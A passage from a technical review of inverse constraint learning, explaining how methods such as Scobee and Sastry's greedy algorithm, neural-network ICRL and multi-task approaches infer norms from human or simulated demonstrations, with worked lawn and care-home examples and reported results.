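Each walker adds ln(1 + e^Δ) to the evidence for the norm, where Δ is the reward the walker gives up by taking the path. When Δ is large, this is almost equal to Δ, so the total evidence is roughly the total reward that walkers have given up. The belief-interval update, by contrast, would produce the same interval in every row.

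These figures assume that all constraints are equally likely beforehand, as Scobee and Sastry do, and that the walkers choose independently. If only one lawn in a thousand had a ban, ten walkers who each gave up little reward by keeping to the path would raise the probability of a ban to just 0.4%, although ten who each gave up a lot would still make it almost certain. If nine of the walkers followed the first, the support for a ban would be closer to 2.1 than to 21.3.

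The learner also needs to know how consistently people pursue rewards, which Scobee and Sastry build into the units of reward. If walkers cared half as much about costs, the support would fall from 21.3 to 13.1 when the path costs 6. It would rise from 1.3 to 3.1 when the path costs 2, because such walkers would have crossed the lawn more often if it were allowed.

Like the railing in the café, a fence around the lawn would explain the behaviour as well as a norm does, and both explanations have the same support, 21.3. Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat prohibited and impossible behaviour alike, so a speed limit and a car's weak engine both count as constraints.

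### Adding constraints one at a time

A learner that could forbid any combination of states and actions would always do best by forbidding everything it had not seen. One remedy is to penalise large sets of constraints, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective with such a penalty. But the number of combinations grows exponentially, so Scobee and Sastry instead use a greedy algorithm that adds one state, action or feature at a time:

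1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of trajectories that would include it under the constraints chosen so far. A trajectory counts once, however often it includes the candidate.
3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
4. Take the remaining candidate with the largest share and calculate how much it would reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted trajectories are from the recorded ones.
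5. If the reduction is above a threshold, add the candidate and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the walkers in the lawn example can also cross a flower bed at a cost of 5 or a car park at a cost of 10, and everyone still takes the path at a cost of 6. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Round | Lawn | Flower bed | Path | Car park | Best candidate | Reduction in KL divergence |
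|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 0.2% | lawn | 1.09, so add it |
| 2 | banned | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | flower bed | 1.30, so add it |
| 3 | banned | banned | 98% | 2% | car park | 0.02, so stop |

The algorithm never forbids the car park, whether or not a ban exists, because hardly anyone would go that way.

The reduction in KL divergence equals −ln(1 − q), which is the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. With a threshold of 0.1, a constraint must therefore remove at least 9.5% of the remaining probability. Scobee and Sastry chose this rule because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The drawback is that one walker on the path justifies a ban on the lawn as well as a hundred do. Additional walkers help only by visiting other places, which eliminates candidate constraints.

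Choosing constraints greedily does not always give the best combination, but the loss is provably limited. After two rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove, and the guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many rounds are run.

In a test on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, agents travelled from one bottom corner to the other and earned more for short routes. From 100 demonstrations and with a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found constraints on a feature, an action and states, all of which were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway. In further runs, false constraints were more common with lower thresholds and with fewer demonstrations.

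In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from walks recorded without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the room. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, though the ones it marked made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free squares. This shows that the calculation can work with human movement, but the volunteers were avoiding an object rather than obeying a norm.

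### Norms that cost nothing to keep

The missed diagonal move illustrates a general weakness of the method. When people lose nothing by keeping a norm, they behave nearly the same with or without it. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm never infers a ban on the lawn if the reward for taking the path exceeds the reward for crossing the lawn by more than about 2.25, even after observing a million walkers.

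A learner that infers norms from the rewards people forgo can miss important ones. If it watches people on a beach, for example, it gets almost no evidence that murder is prohibited.

This would be harmless if the learner had the same goals and abilities as the demonstrators, since it would have no reason to cross the lawn either. But kerbs might slow a delivery robot on the path, so that its penalty is 10 for taking the path and 4 for crossing the lawn. If it learned from walkers for whom the path had the lower penalty, it would not have learned of any ban and would almost certainly cross the lawn.

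The best evidence for a norm comes from people who follow it despite a strong reason to break it, like the hurried customer in the café. A walker who gives up a reward of 5 by taking the path adds 5.0 to the log-likelihood of a ban, about as much as 39 walkers combined whose reward is 2 higher on the path.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions, and it has to know where each action leads. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements. They replaced the list with a neural network ζ (zeta), which gives each pair of state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The value of a trajectory is the product of the values of its steps. Training alternates between a policy and the network:

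1. Train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while almost never doing what the network currently forbids. A multiplier on violations rises when the policy commits too many and falls when it commits few.
2. Record trajectories from this policy.
3. Adjust the network to raise the values of what the demonstrators did and lower the values of what the policy did. Where the two behave alike, the changes cancel out.
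4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

In the lawn example with the high-penalty path, the first policy crosses the lawn 88% of the time and the demonstrators never do. The push to lower the lawn's value is proportional to the difference between these rates, 0.88. If the path's penalty is 2, the difference is only 0.12. The network therefore depends on forgone reward, as the greedy algorithm does. Anwar and colleagues also add a term that favours values near 1, to keep the number of constraints small, which makes a weak push even less likely to produce a ban.

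Training a new policy in every round is slow, so the method updates the network several times with the same recorded trajectories, reweighting them to allow for the changes. It stops and trains a new policy when the old and new versions could differ too much.

The first experiment tested whether constraints could prevent an agent from exploiting a badly designed reward. The agent was supposed to drive laps of a rectangular track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile, but it could earn more by repeatedly moving on and off one tile. The other two experiments used simulated robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" whose state consists of 113 numbers. Both could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the demonstrators stayed out of a region behind the start. The method matched the demonstrators' performance in all three experiments, as did a competing method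 adapted from imitation learning, while a simple classifier did much worse.

The rivals failed when Anwar and colleagues applied the ant's constraints to a different robot with a different reward, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the new method's constraints let these agents perform as well as the demonstrators. The rivals' constraints prevented violations but ruled out so much else that the agents earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraints. This test matters for norm learning because a norm should apply to people with different goals and abilities, and a learner that has only found a description of one demonstrator's habits will fail it.

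In 2020 this was a large step beyond a 9-by-9 grid. The method still assumes hard constraints, predictable outcomes and a simulator for training the policy. Its constraints also depend only on the current state and action, so it cannot represent a norm about order, such as knocking before entering, unless the state includes the history. *ILCL* (2025) instead learns constraints on whole sequences.

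### The contest between policy and constraint

Other researchers describe the same alternation as a game between two players, one choosing a policy and the other choosing a cost function. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, set out a version by Kim and colleagues:

minimise over π: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

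subject to: the maximum over c of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) is at most 0.

Here π is the learner's policy, π_E is the demonstrators' policy, r is the known reward and c is a possible cost function. J is a policy's expected total reward or cost. The first line maximises the learner's expected reward relative to the demonstrators'. The second requires the learner's expected cost to be no higher than the demonstrators' under any available cost function.

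In practice, the constraint player picks the cost function that best separates the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators'. The policy player then earns as much reward as it can while keeping that cost below a limit. They take turns until the constraint player can no longer find a cost function that separates the two sets of behaviour.

Suppose the path costs 6 and the lawn costs 4. The policy player begins with no constraint and crosses the lawn. The demonstrators never do this, so the constraint player puts a high cost on the lawn. The policy player then switches to the path, and the game ends with a ban. If the path costs only 2, the policy player takes it from the start. Its behaviour already matches the demonstrators', so the game ends without a ban, however many walkers the learner has seen. The small support of 1.3 in the earlier calculation came from assuming that walkers sometimes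 make poor choices, which a policy that always maximises reward never does.

Observing demonstrators with different tasks can solve this problem, as long as the same constraint applies to all the tasks. The formula then adds up the differences over all the tasks but uses a single cost function. Someone walking to the gate may have no reason to cross the lawn, but it is a shortcut for someone walking to the bus stop. Yang and Sibai report that Kim and colleagues used this approach to recover tighter constraints, which forbid less of what is actually allowed. However, the learner must know the reward for each task, and inference is harder if it does not know what people want or if they want different things.

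### When someone crosses the lawn

Suppose an eleventh walker crosses the lawn. The likelihood of a hard ban drops to zero, even though the other ten walkers kept to the path, and the greedy algorithm discards the ban in step 3. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that all the demonstrations must be free of violations and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. This requirement is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to learn norms by watching the public.

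The constraint can instead be treated as a penalty that other considerations can outweigh. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), constraints on actions, states and features can each have a different penalty. In the lawn example, the penalty that best explains one crossing in eleven walks is 2 + ln 10 = 4.3. It raises the log-likelihood by 18.0 compared with no penalty, so most of the support for the norm remains despite the violation.

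The eleventh walker's violation gives a rough measure of how much the norm weighs against other costs, whereas perfect compliance would be consistent with both a mild norm and a severe one. An agent with this penalty would also make sensible exceptions. If flooding raised the cost of the path to 20, for example, the agent would cross the lawn at a total cost of 8.3.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" differently, to mean a limit that holds on average. In its example, a hard limit of 3 units of energy applies to every trajectory, while a soft limit allows some trajectories to use more, provided the average is no higher than 3. Gaurav and colleagues argue that hard constraints are unsuitable where outcomes are partly random, because the chance of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. A soft constraint also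 tolerates errors in the sensor data.

Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm keeps a growing collection of policies. It finds the policy that earns the most reward within the current limit and adds it to the collection. It then changes the cost function to make the policies in the collection as costly as possible, starting with the least costly, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the limit. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the demonstrators' behaviour if only one policy can earn the demonstrators' reward. The practical version replaces the collection with a weighted mixture of policies. It lacks this guarantee, but it converged in their experiments, which included data from highway driving.

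Applied to the lawn, the method could set the limit at 1 and learn a cost of 11 per crossing, which allows one crossing in every eleven walks. An agent that maximised its reward under this limit would cross that often, treating the rate at which people break the norm as a permitted rate. This is reasonable for the energy rule, but few groups would accept it for rules against stealing or reading a patient's notes. If the violators are just careless, a designer should make the agent stricter than the people it learned from.

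An agent can also learn the behaviour without learning the constraint. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) maximise a known reward while keeping the agent's behaviour within a set distance of the demonstrators'. A distance of zero corresponds to hard constraints and a larger one to soft constraints. This avoids the computation needed to estimate a cost function repeatedly, but it leaves no separate norm to inspect, correct or give to another agent. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), they try to balance caution against following high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps.

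### Places from which violation is unavoidable

Work since 2025 has made it clearer what these methods learn. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under certain conditions, an ideal constraint learner recovers the backward reachable set rather than just the set of forbidden states. The backward reachable set also includes every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid a forbidden one.

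For people on foot the two sets are the same, because they can stop at the edge of the lawn. But a cyclist who is one metre from the edge at full speed will end up on the grass. Careful cyclists never get into that position, so the learner will mark it as forbidden too. This is useful for safety, but the learned constraint depends on the cyclists' brakes as well as the norm. A heavy delivery robot that needs more room to stop could obey everything it learned from the cyclists and still roll onto the lawn.

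Yang and Sibai use the learned set to build a control barrier function, which assigns a number to each state and marks out a region that the system can always stay inside by choosing a suitable action. A safety filter can then replace a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. To build the barrier function, they first train a constraint function to separate states that the demonstrators visited from states that a simulated agent visited. They then use the constraint function to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train the barrier function on these labels.

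They tested the method on four simulated systems and compared it with a barrier function trained on the true labels. The table gives the percentages of runs that ended in a collision or reached the goal.

| Task | Learned labels: collisions | Learned labels: goal reached | True labels: collisions | True labels: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot passing an obstacle | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
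| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Car passing an obstacle | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor staying off the ground | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai describe the results as comparable, which is fair for the pendulum and the car but not for the quadrotor. Some of the quadrotor's collisions came from a shortcut in training, but without it the collision rate fell only to 9.3%, still far above 1.5%. An existing method that did not use forgone reward did much worse on most tasks. It treats the edge of the region the demonstrators visited as unsafe, and it led to collisions in 69.3% of the car's runs and 75% of the quadrotor's.

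Another limit appeared with the simple robot, whose demonstrators stayed fairly close to the obstacle. The learned constraint covered both the obstacle and the empty space further away. Yang and Sibai expected this, because the method needs demonstrations that cover the allowed states well. In a real building, such an agent might treat a corridor as off limits because no demonstrator happened to use it.

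### Choosing informative demonstrations

The methods described so far use whatever demonstrations they receive. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the learner choose where each demonstration starts and ends.

Their learner looks for points where a demonstrator could shorten the route by moving slightly to one side but does not. If the demonstrator is choosing the best available route, the boundary of a forbidden area must be at that point. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best solution to a problem with constraints, express this by giving each constraint a multiplier that can be positive only where the route touches the boundary. The multiplier measures how much the demonstrator would gain if the boundary moved slightly, so it again measures forgone reward.

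The learner enters these points into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every location. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw several possible boundaries that fit the data so far.
2. On each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal, both probably safe, such that the shortest allowed route between them would press against the boundary near that point.
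4. Obtain a demonstration between them, add it to the data and repeat.

Qiu and colleagues compared this active learner with one that chose starts and goals at random. They tested both with a simulated vehicle and three obstacles of complicated shape. Of the 2,500 locations checked for each obstacle, the active learner misjudged 1, 0 and 11, and the random one misjudged 53, 22 and 127. With a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the active learner was 99.2% accurate and the random one 94.2%. The improvement came mostly from locations near the boundary. They also report better results on a physical robot arm, but give no accuracy figure.

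For norms, this means finding or creating situations in which people are tempted to break them. To learn whether the lawn is off limits, a robot could ask someone to fetch a parcel from directly across it. Asking outright would usually be simpler, so staged errands make most sense when people cannot state the norm precisely, as with a norm about how closely they may pass a stranger. A robot that can only watch could still pay more attention to people in a hurry.

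Methods like that of Anwar and colleagues let a policy try things out, which is acceptable in a simulator but not among real people. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out that even the main method that learns from fixed data needs some recordings from agents that may have broken the constraint. Their method uses only safe demonstrations. It learns from them how actions change the state near the demonstrated behaviour, then generates imaginary variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. It treats these variations as evidence of what is forbidden and combines them with a simplified form of the KKT conditions to train a neural network. On simulated robots, they report better safety than existing methods for fixed data, with less data.

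The imaginary variations return to the 2018 idea of looking for better trajectories that nobody took. They allow constraints to be learned without breaking them, but only constraints that reduced the demonstrators' reward. If crossing the lawn would earn no more than staying on the path, the method cannot learn that the lawn is off limits.

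## Inferring constraints when rewards are unknown and demonstrators differ

A learner that measures forgone reward must know what people want. A robot that watches strangers rarely knows this, so it cannot tell whether they avoid something because they dislike it or because a norm forbids it. The difference matters because the robot should follow people's norms but has no reason to share their dislikes.

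### Distaste or obedience

Suppose carers in a care home push a meal trolley from the kitchen to the dining room. The route through the lounge has a cost of 2 and the corridor has a cost of 4, yet every carer takes the corridor. A norm may forbid trolleys in the lounge, or the carers may dislike the loud television there, which would add a cost of 10. The table shows what each explanation predicts if carers choose routes by the same maximum-entropy rule as the walkers at the lawn.

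| Situation | Cost of the other route | Use of the lounge if carers dislike it | Use of the lounge if a norm forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor open | 4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Corridor closed, so the other route is outdoors | 20 | 99.97% | 0% |

While the corridor is open, the two explanations are almost indistinguishable. If ten carers all take the corridor, their choices have a likelihood of 1 under the ban and 0.997 under the dislike. Even with a thousand carers, the likelihoods are 1 and 0.72. When the corridor is closed, a single carer who pushes the trolley through the rain multiplies the odds of the ban over the dislike by about 3,000.

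The changed task measures only how strong the carers' reason is. A dislike of 30 would also send them outdoors, and a soft norm with a penalty of 10 would produce the same behaviour as a dislike of 10. To separate norms from tastes, the learner needs a further assumption, commonly that tastes vary from person to person while norms apply to everybody.

### Shared constraints and personal tastes

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) build a method that assumes the demonstrators belong to a fixed number of groups. Each group has its own reward weights for features of the environment, such as types of terrain, but all groups face the same hard constraints. The learner receives a mixed set of trajectories with no labels showing who produced which.

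The method uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with hidden groups:

1. Start with no constraints and random weights for each group.
2. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it came from each group.
3. Update each group's share of the population. Adjust its reward weights so that the predicted amount of each feature moves closer to the amount in the group's trajectories, counting each trajectory by its probability of belonging there.
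4. Add constraints with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, but score each unvisited state by how much its prohibition would increase the likelihood of all the groups' trajectories together. Stop when no increase is above a threshold.
5. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

Suppose two groups are equally common and their feasible trajectories have the same total weight in the formula. If a trajectory has a reward of 3 for the first group and 0 for the second, the probability that it came from the first group is e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.95.

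Varied goals help with step 4. If only one group would be tempted to enter a state, that group's absence is enough to infer a ban, and the other group's indifference does not count against it. A population with many different goals therefore tests more possible norms than a uniform one.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Simulated travellers went from one corner to the opposite one and could not cross water. Ten trajectories came from travellers who liked grass and ten from travellers who liked rocks. The method recovered each group's main preference and marked the water as forbidden, along with some ordinary tiles that neither group had visited.

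Shah and colleagues compared their method on a 5-by-5 grid with the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues and with *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends Scobee and Sastry's algorithm to uncertain outcomes. Both of these methods assume a known reward and a single kind of demonstrator. The error is the mean squared difference between the true and inferred constraints. The last two rows come from a separate test, averaged over 50 runs, in which Shah and colleagues varied the number of groups in their method.

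| Method | Groups assumed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | 1 | 0.36 |
| *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shah and colleagues | 2 | 0.027 |
| Shah and colleagues, separate test | 1 | 0.0267 |
| Shah and colleagues, separate test | 2 | 0.0233 |

If each cell counts as either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.36 means nine wrong cells out of 25, and 0.027 means fewer than one. This is a large improvement, but the last two rows suggest that little of it comes from dividing the demonstrators into groups. With a single group the error is only 0.0034 higher, a small difference given standard deviations of more than 0.03. Adding the second group did significantly improve the model's fit to the trajectories. For finding the constraints, however, fitting the rewards at all may have mattered more than fitting them separately for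 each group.

With two groups, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden states, and 86.9% of the states it marked as forbidden really were. False constraints were more common with very few trajectories, and slightly more common when the grid grew while the number of trajectories stayed at 20.

The experiment does not test whether the method can distinguish dislike from obedience. Shah and colleagues describe the negative weights it learned for water as correct, so the travellers apparently disliked the terrain they were also unable to enter, and either reason alone would have kept them out.

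The line between a constraint and a strong dislike is partly arbitrary in the mathematics too. Nobody ever enters the water, so each adjustment in step 3 lowers its reward weight as long as no constraint covers it. The weight has no lower limit, so if the designer let step 3 run long enough before step 4, it would fall so far that a ban would add almost nothing to the likelihood. The learner would then infer a strong dislike of water from the same trajectories instead of a constraint. The result depends on the number of adjustments, the threshold and whether the designer included water among the features.

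### Groups with different norms

Suppose staff in the care home are allowed to enter the medicine room and residents are not. The staff's visits remove the room from the list of candidates in step 4, so the method cannot infer the ban. If the designer has included the room as a feature, the residents' avoidance gives that feature a negative weight, as if residents disliked medicine rooms. If the room is not a feature, their avoidance may distort the weights of other features that are common there.

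If residents and staff all stay out of the boiler room because it is hot, the learner can also make the opposite mistake and infer a ban from their shared dislike. The assumption that norms are shared and tastes are not therefore fails for both norms and tastes, and Malle and colleagues' objection about the classroom still applies.

One response is to infer separate constraints for each group. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe an earlier method of this kind, Multi-Modal ICRL, which assumes the demonstrations come from a mixture of experts who may follow different sets of constraints. This could represent the rule about the medicine room. But once each group can have its own constraints, the learner can no longer tell a norm from a taste by whether it is shared. It would need to see the same group in different tasks, or know people's roles and ask them.

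Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must choose the number of groups in advance and that the method cannot represent soft constraints. They propose learning the number of groups from the data. They also suggest applying the method to cancer treatment, where patients weigh longer survival against fewer side effects differently, but the same toxicity limits and eligibility criteria apply to all of them. Cancer treatment fits the assumption of shared constraints better than most social settings do, because clinicians have already written down many of those constraints.

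### A safe region without known rewards

A learner can also avoid explaining people's behaviour. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that every demonstrator has a different, unknown reward but keeps within the same limits. Each limit applies to an average cost, a weighted sum of known features. If two ways of behaving keep within such limits, any mixture of them does too.

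Suppose a rule allows carers on night rounds to cause at most 6 minutes of disturbance on average, adding minutes of noise to minutes of light. The learner does not know this rule. It observes one carer who averages no noise and 6 minutes of light, another who averages 4 minutes of noise and 2 of light, and a third who causes neither. It can safely copy the first carer on half of its rounds and the second on the other half, for an average of 2 minutes of noise and 4 of light. It cannot conclude that 5 minutes of noise and no light would be acceptable, although the rule allows it. If it also observed a fourth carer who averages 6 minutes of noise and no light, mixtures of the four carers' behaviour would cover everything the rule allows.

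Lindner and colleagues prove that if all the demonstrators were safe, every policy in the region of mixtures is also safe, even if the demonstrators were bad at their tasks. They also prove that no larger region is certain to be safe, since for any policy outside the region, some rewards and constraints would explain the same demonstrations and forbid that policy. If the demonstrators pursue varied goals at least approximately well, they tend to push against the constraints in different directions, and the learner's performance approaches the best that the true constraints allow as the number of demonstrators grows.

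The same paper shows why a learner cannot always express such limits as a reward. Suppose a carer gains 1 by taking the lounge instead of the corridor but may do so on at most half of all trips. The best permitted policy is to take the lounge on exactly half of them. A reward function can make this policy optimal only by valuing both routes equally, but then taking the lounge on every trip is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule. If a second carer gains 3 from the lounge under the same limit, a lounge penalty of 1 would explain the first carer's behaviour and a penalty of 3 the second's, so no single penalty explains both.

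This argument applies to limits on averages. For an outright ban, any penalty larger than what anyone could gain by breaking it would work, although the learner would still need to know how large that gain could be. Many everyday prohibitions are closer to bans than to quotas.

Lindner and colleagues' method consistently returned safe policies in grids of 100 cells, with limits on how often agents could visit ten of them. Three versions of IRL did not, including one that received the demonstrators' true rewards. Reusing the best demonstrated policy worked as well as Lindner's method until the experimenters changed how actions affected the environment, which made that policy unsafe.

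They also simulated cars at a road junction. The method learned constraints from cars that turned left or right, which let another car go straight on safely. It performed well with about 200 demonstrations. But when the optimiser found no acceptable policy, the car stopped before the junction, so some of the recorded safety came from not crossing. The IRL agents usually avoided crashes, since crashes also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances. A norm learner is most needed for rules like these, because drivers gain something by breaking them.

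The guarantee depends on every demonstrator being safe. A single reckless driver would enlarge the region, and the method would then treat mixtures that include that driver's behaviour as safe. The guarantee also requires a list of features that covers what the norm concerns. The main limitation is that the method infers only a region of acceptable behaviour, so a robot could stay inside it without having learned whether carers avoid the lounge because of a norm or because of the television.

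### One constraint across many tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) still assume that rewards are known but let the tasks differ. They extend an idea from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, which looked for one constraint shared across tasks. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table.

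Their method extends the game between a policy player and a constraint player to multiple tasks. With one task, the constraint player can do well by forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do, because a policy that acts partly at random has some chance of reaching every state. With several tasks, wrongly forbidding a corridor, for example, fails if a demonstrator goes through it in any of them.

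The test used a simulated maze with ten combinations of start and goal. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall carried a penalty that was hidden from the learner. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers also failed, but one network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

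The method avoids the problem with a single penalty because it can use a different multiplier for the shared cost in each task. In the two-carer example, the cost of using the lounge could be the same for both carers, with a multiplier of 1 for one and 3 for the other.

Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are pairs of states and actions, none of them a mixture of the others, and in each task the constraint must reduce the reward the demonstrator can get. A 5-by-5 grid with four actions per cell would need 100 such policies to meet this condition. They regard exact identification as the wrong goal and prove a weaker result, that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, observing enough tasks makes the agent nearly as safe as the demonstrators on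 average. The number of tasks in this bound grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples when the length of a task doubles.

Kim and colleagues criticise Lindner and colleagues' method because it can only recombine demonstrated behaviour, so it may perform very badly on a new task. The car that went straight on shows that mixtures of average features can allow more than replaying recorded routes, but the objection holds wherever the new task requires behaviour outside the region. Kim and colleagues' own method needs a reward function for each person, which is hard to get outside a simulator. For a robot that watches carers, a workable compromise might be to infer where each one is going and assume that they all give ordinary weight to time and effort. This would not reveal the dislike of the television, unless some carers had errands that made it worthwhile to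 enter the lounge despite the noise.

A constraint shared across tasks also has to apply in all of them. If carers may cut through the lounge in an emergency, the learner must distinguish emergency trips from ordinary ones. Otherwise it will count the emergency trips as evidence that the lounge is open to everyone.

### Places that nobody visits

False bans on unvisited tiles, like those in Shah and colleagues' grid, are a recurring problem. In the grid test of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, the sixth constraint the algorithm added was wrong. It lay on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered, and the algorithm missed the real constraints beyond it.

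The imagined variations of Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about such places. They create each variation by randomly varying a demonstrator's actions over 24 steps. They train the constraint network to treat the variation as forbidden only if its predicted reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than that of the demonstrator's own actions.

This step is sound if the demonstrator chose the best allowed trajectory and the predictions are exact, because any variation that earns more must then break a constraint somewhere. Some steps of the variation may be allowed, but the training rule raises the constraint value averaged over all its steps. Zhang and colleagues report that, in practice, many of the steps were forbidden.

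In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for the main earlier method for fixed data. For every method, the test classified the 15% of the floor with the highest scores as forbidden, so it measured how well each method located the forbidden area but not whether the method could judge the area's size. On five simulated robots, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one.

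The method depends heavily on an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's approximation, violations on one four-legged robot rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per thousand steps. Training the network to match how the reward changes from place to place, as well as its values, reduced this to 67.0. Even this test was easier than the problem of the carers, because the network learned from the true reward rather than from behaviour. If a learner wrongly believed that the carers would enjoy the lounge, it would treat its imagined trips through the lounge as strong evidence of a ban.

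The variations also start from demonstrated states and last only 24 steps, so they provide no direct evidence about places far from any demonstration. The predictions become less reliable with distance.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) adjust the agent's Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, rather than infer a constraint for unvisited states. A second network estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. Where this probability is low, the agent receives a penalty in place of most of the task reward. Training also lowers any Q-value that exceeds the value of the most similar demonstrated state. The agent therefore cannot value an unfamiliar shortcut much more highly than familiar behaviour, but it can still cross unfamiliar states and learn how to return from them.

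The tests covered four tasks, each with 40 demonstrations that people recorded using a keyboard, never breaking a constraint. The table compares the new method with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that ignores constraints, with "cost" measuring constraint violations.

| Task | Human reward | Ordinary agent: reward | Ordinary agent: cost | New method: reward | New method: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
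| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 11.4 | 27.5 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Circling within boundaries | 24.3 | 58.8 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 | 19.5 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 70.1 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 | 1.5 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 57.2 |

The new method reduced violations on every task, but it was far less safe than the people it learned from and earned less reward than they did on three tasks. An earlier method that infers constraints had a lower cost on the circling task, at 5.5, with a similar reward. Its cost was also lower on the button task, but its reward fell to −14.1.

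Like their 2025 method, this one produces no explicit norm that a carer could inspect or correct. A robot trained this way would also be cautious about opening a store cupboard that nobody had needed to open during the recordings.

### Little evidence, mixed evidence and ambiguous evidence

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm returns one set of constraints with no measure of uncertainty. Shah and colleagues' method calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group, but it also returns a single set of constraints. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over possible sets of constraints.

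With such a distribution, the learner can distinguish a shortage of data from conflicting data. Suppose it estimates how often carers take the lounge, initially treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It also compares the ban with the dislike of 10, starting from even odds. The table shows three possible states of its evidence, all with the corridor open.

| Observations | Average estimate of lounge use | 95% range | Probability of the ban |
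|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 50% |
| 50 of 100 carers use the lounge | 50% | 40% to 60% | 0% |
| None of 1,000 carers uses the lounge | 0.1% | 0% to 0.4% | 58% |

The first two rows have the same average, but the range is much narrower once the learner has seen a hundred carers.

A learner that considers only hard constraints cannot distinguish a divided group from a group with no norm, because a single violation rules out a ban. A learner with soft constraints would infer a moderate penalty and become more confident in it as data accumulated. It would still confuse a mild norm that everybody holds with a strict norm that half the carers reject, unless it estimated separate penalties for separate groups.

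In the last row, the learner has plenty of consistent data showing almost exactly what carers do. To find out why they do it, the learner needs to see what happens when the corridor is closed, or ask.

Existing methods address parts of this problem. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes a confidence level chosen by the user and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence. The method also indicates when there are too few demonstrations, so that the user can collect more. However, the guarantee only protects against constraints that are too lenient. A constraint that forbids everything would satisfy it, so users also need to check how well an agent can perform under the constraint.

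Conflicting demonstrations become useful if somebody sorts them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask the user to rank groups of demonstrations, which may contain different levels of violation. Their method infers constraints of different severity from the ranking, without training a new policy at every step. In the care home, a manager could rank trolley rounds that kept to the corridor above those that cut through the lounge. This would resolve much of the doubt about the television, because the learner would have the manager's judgement of the behaviour and would no longer rely only on observing the carers' choices.

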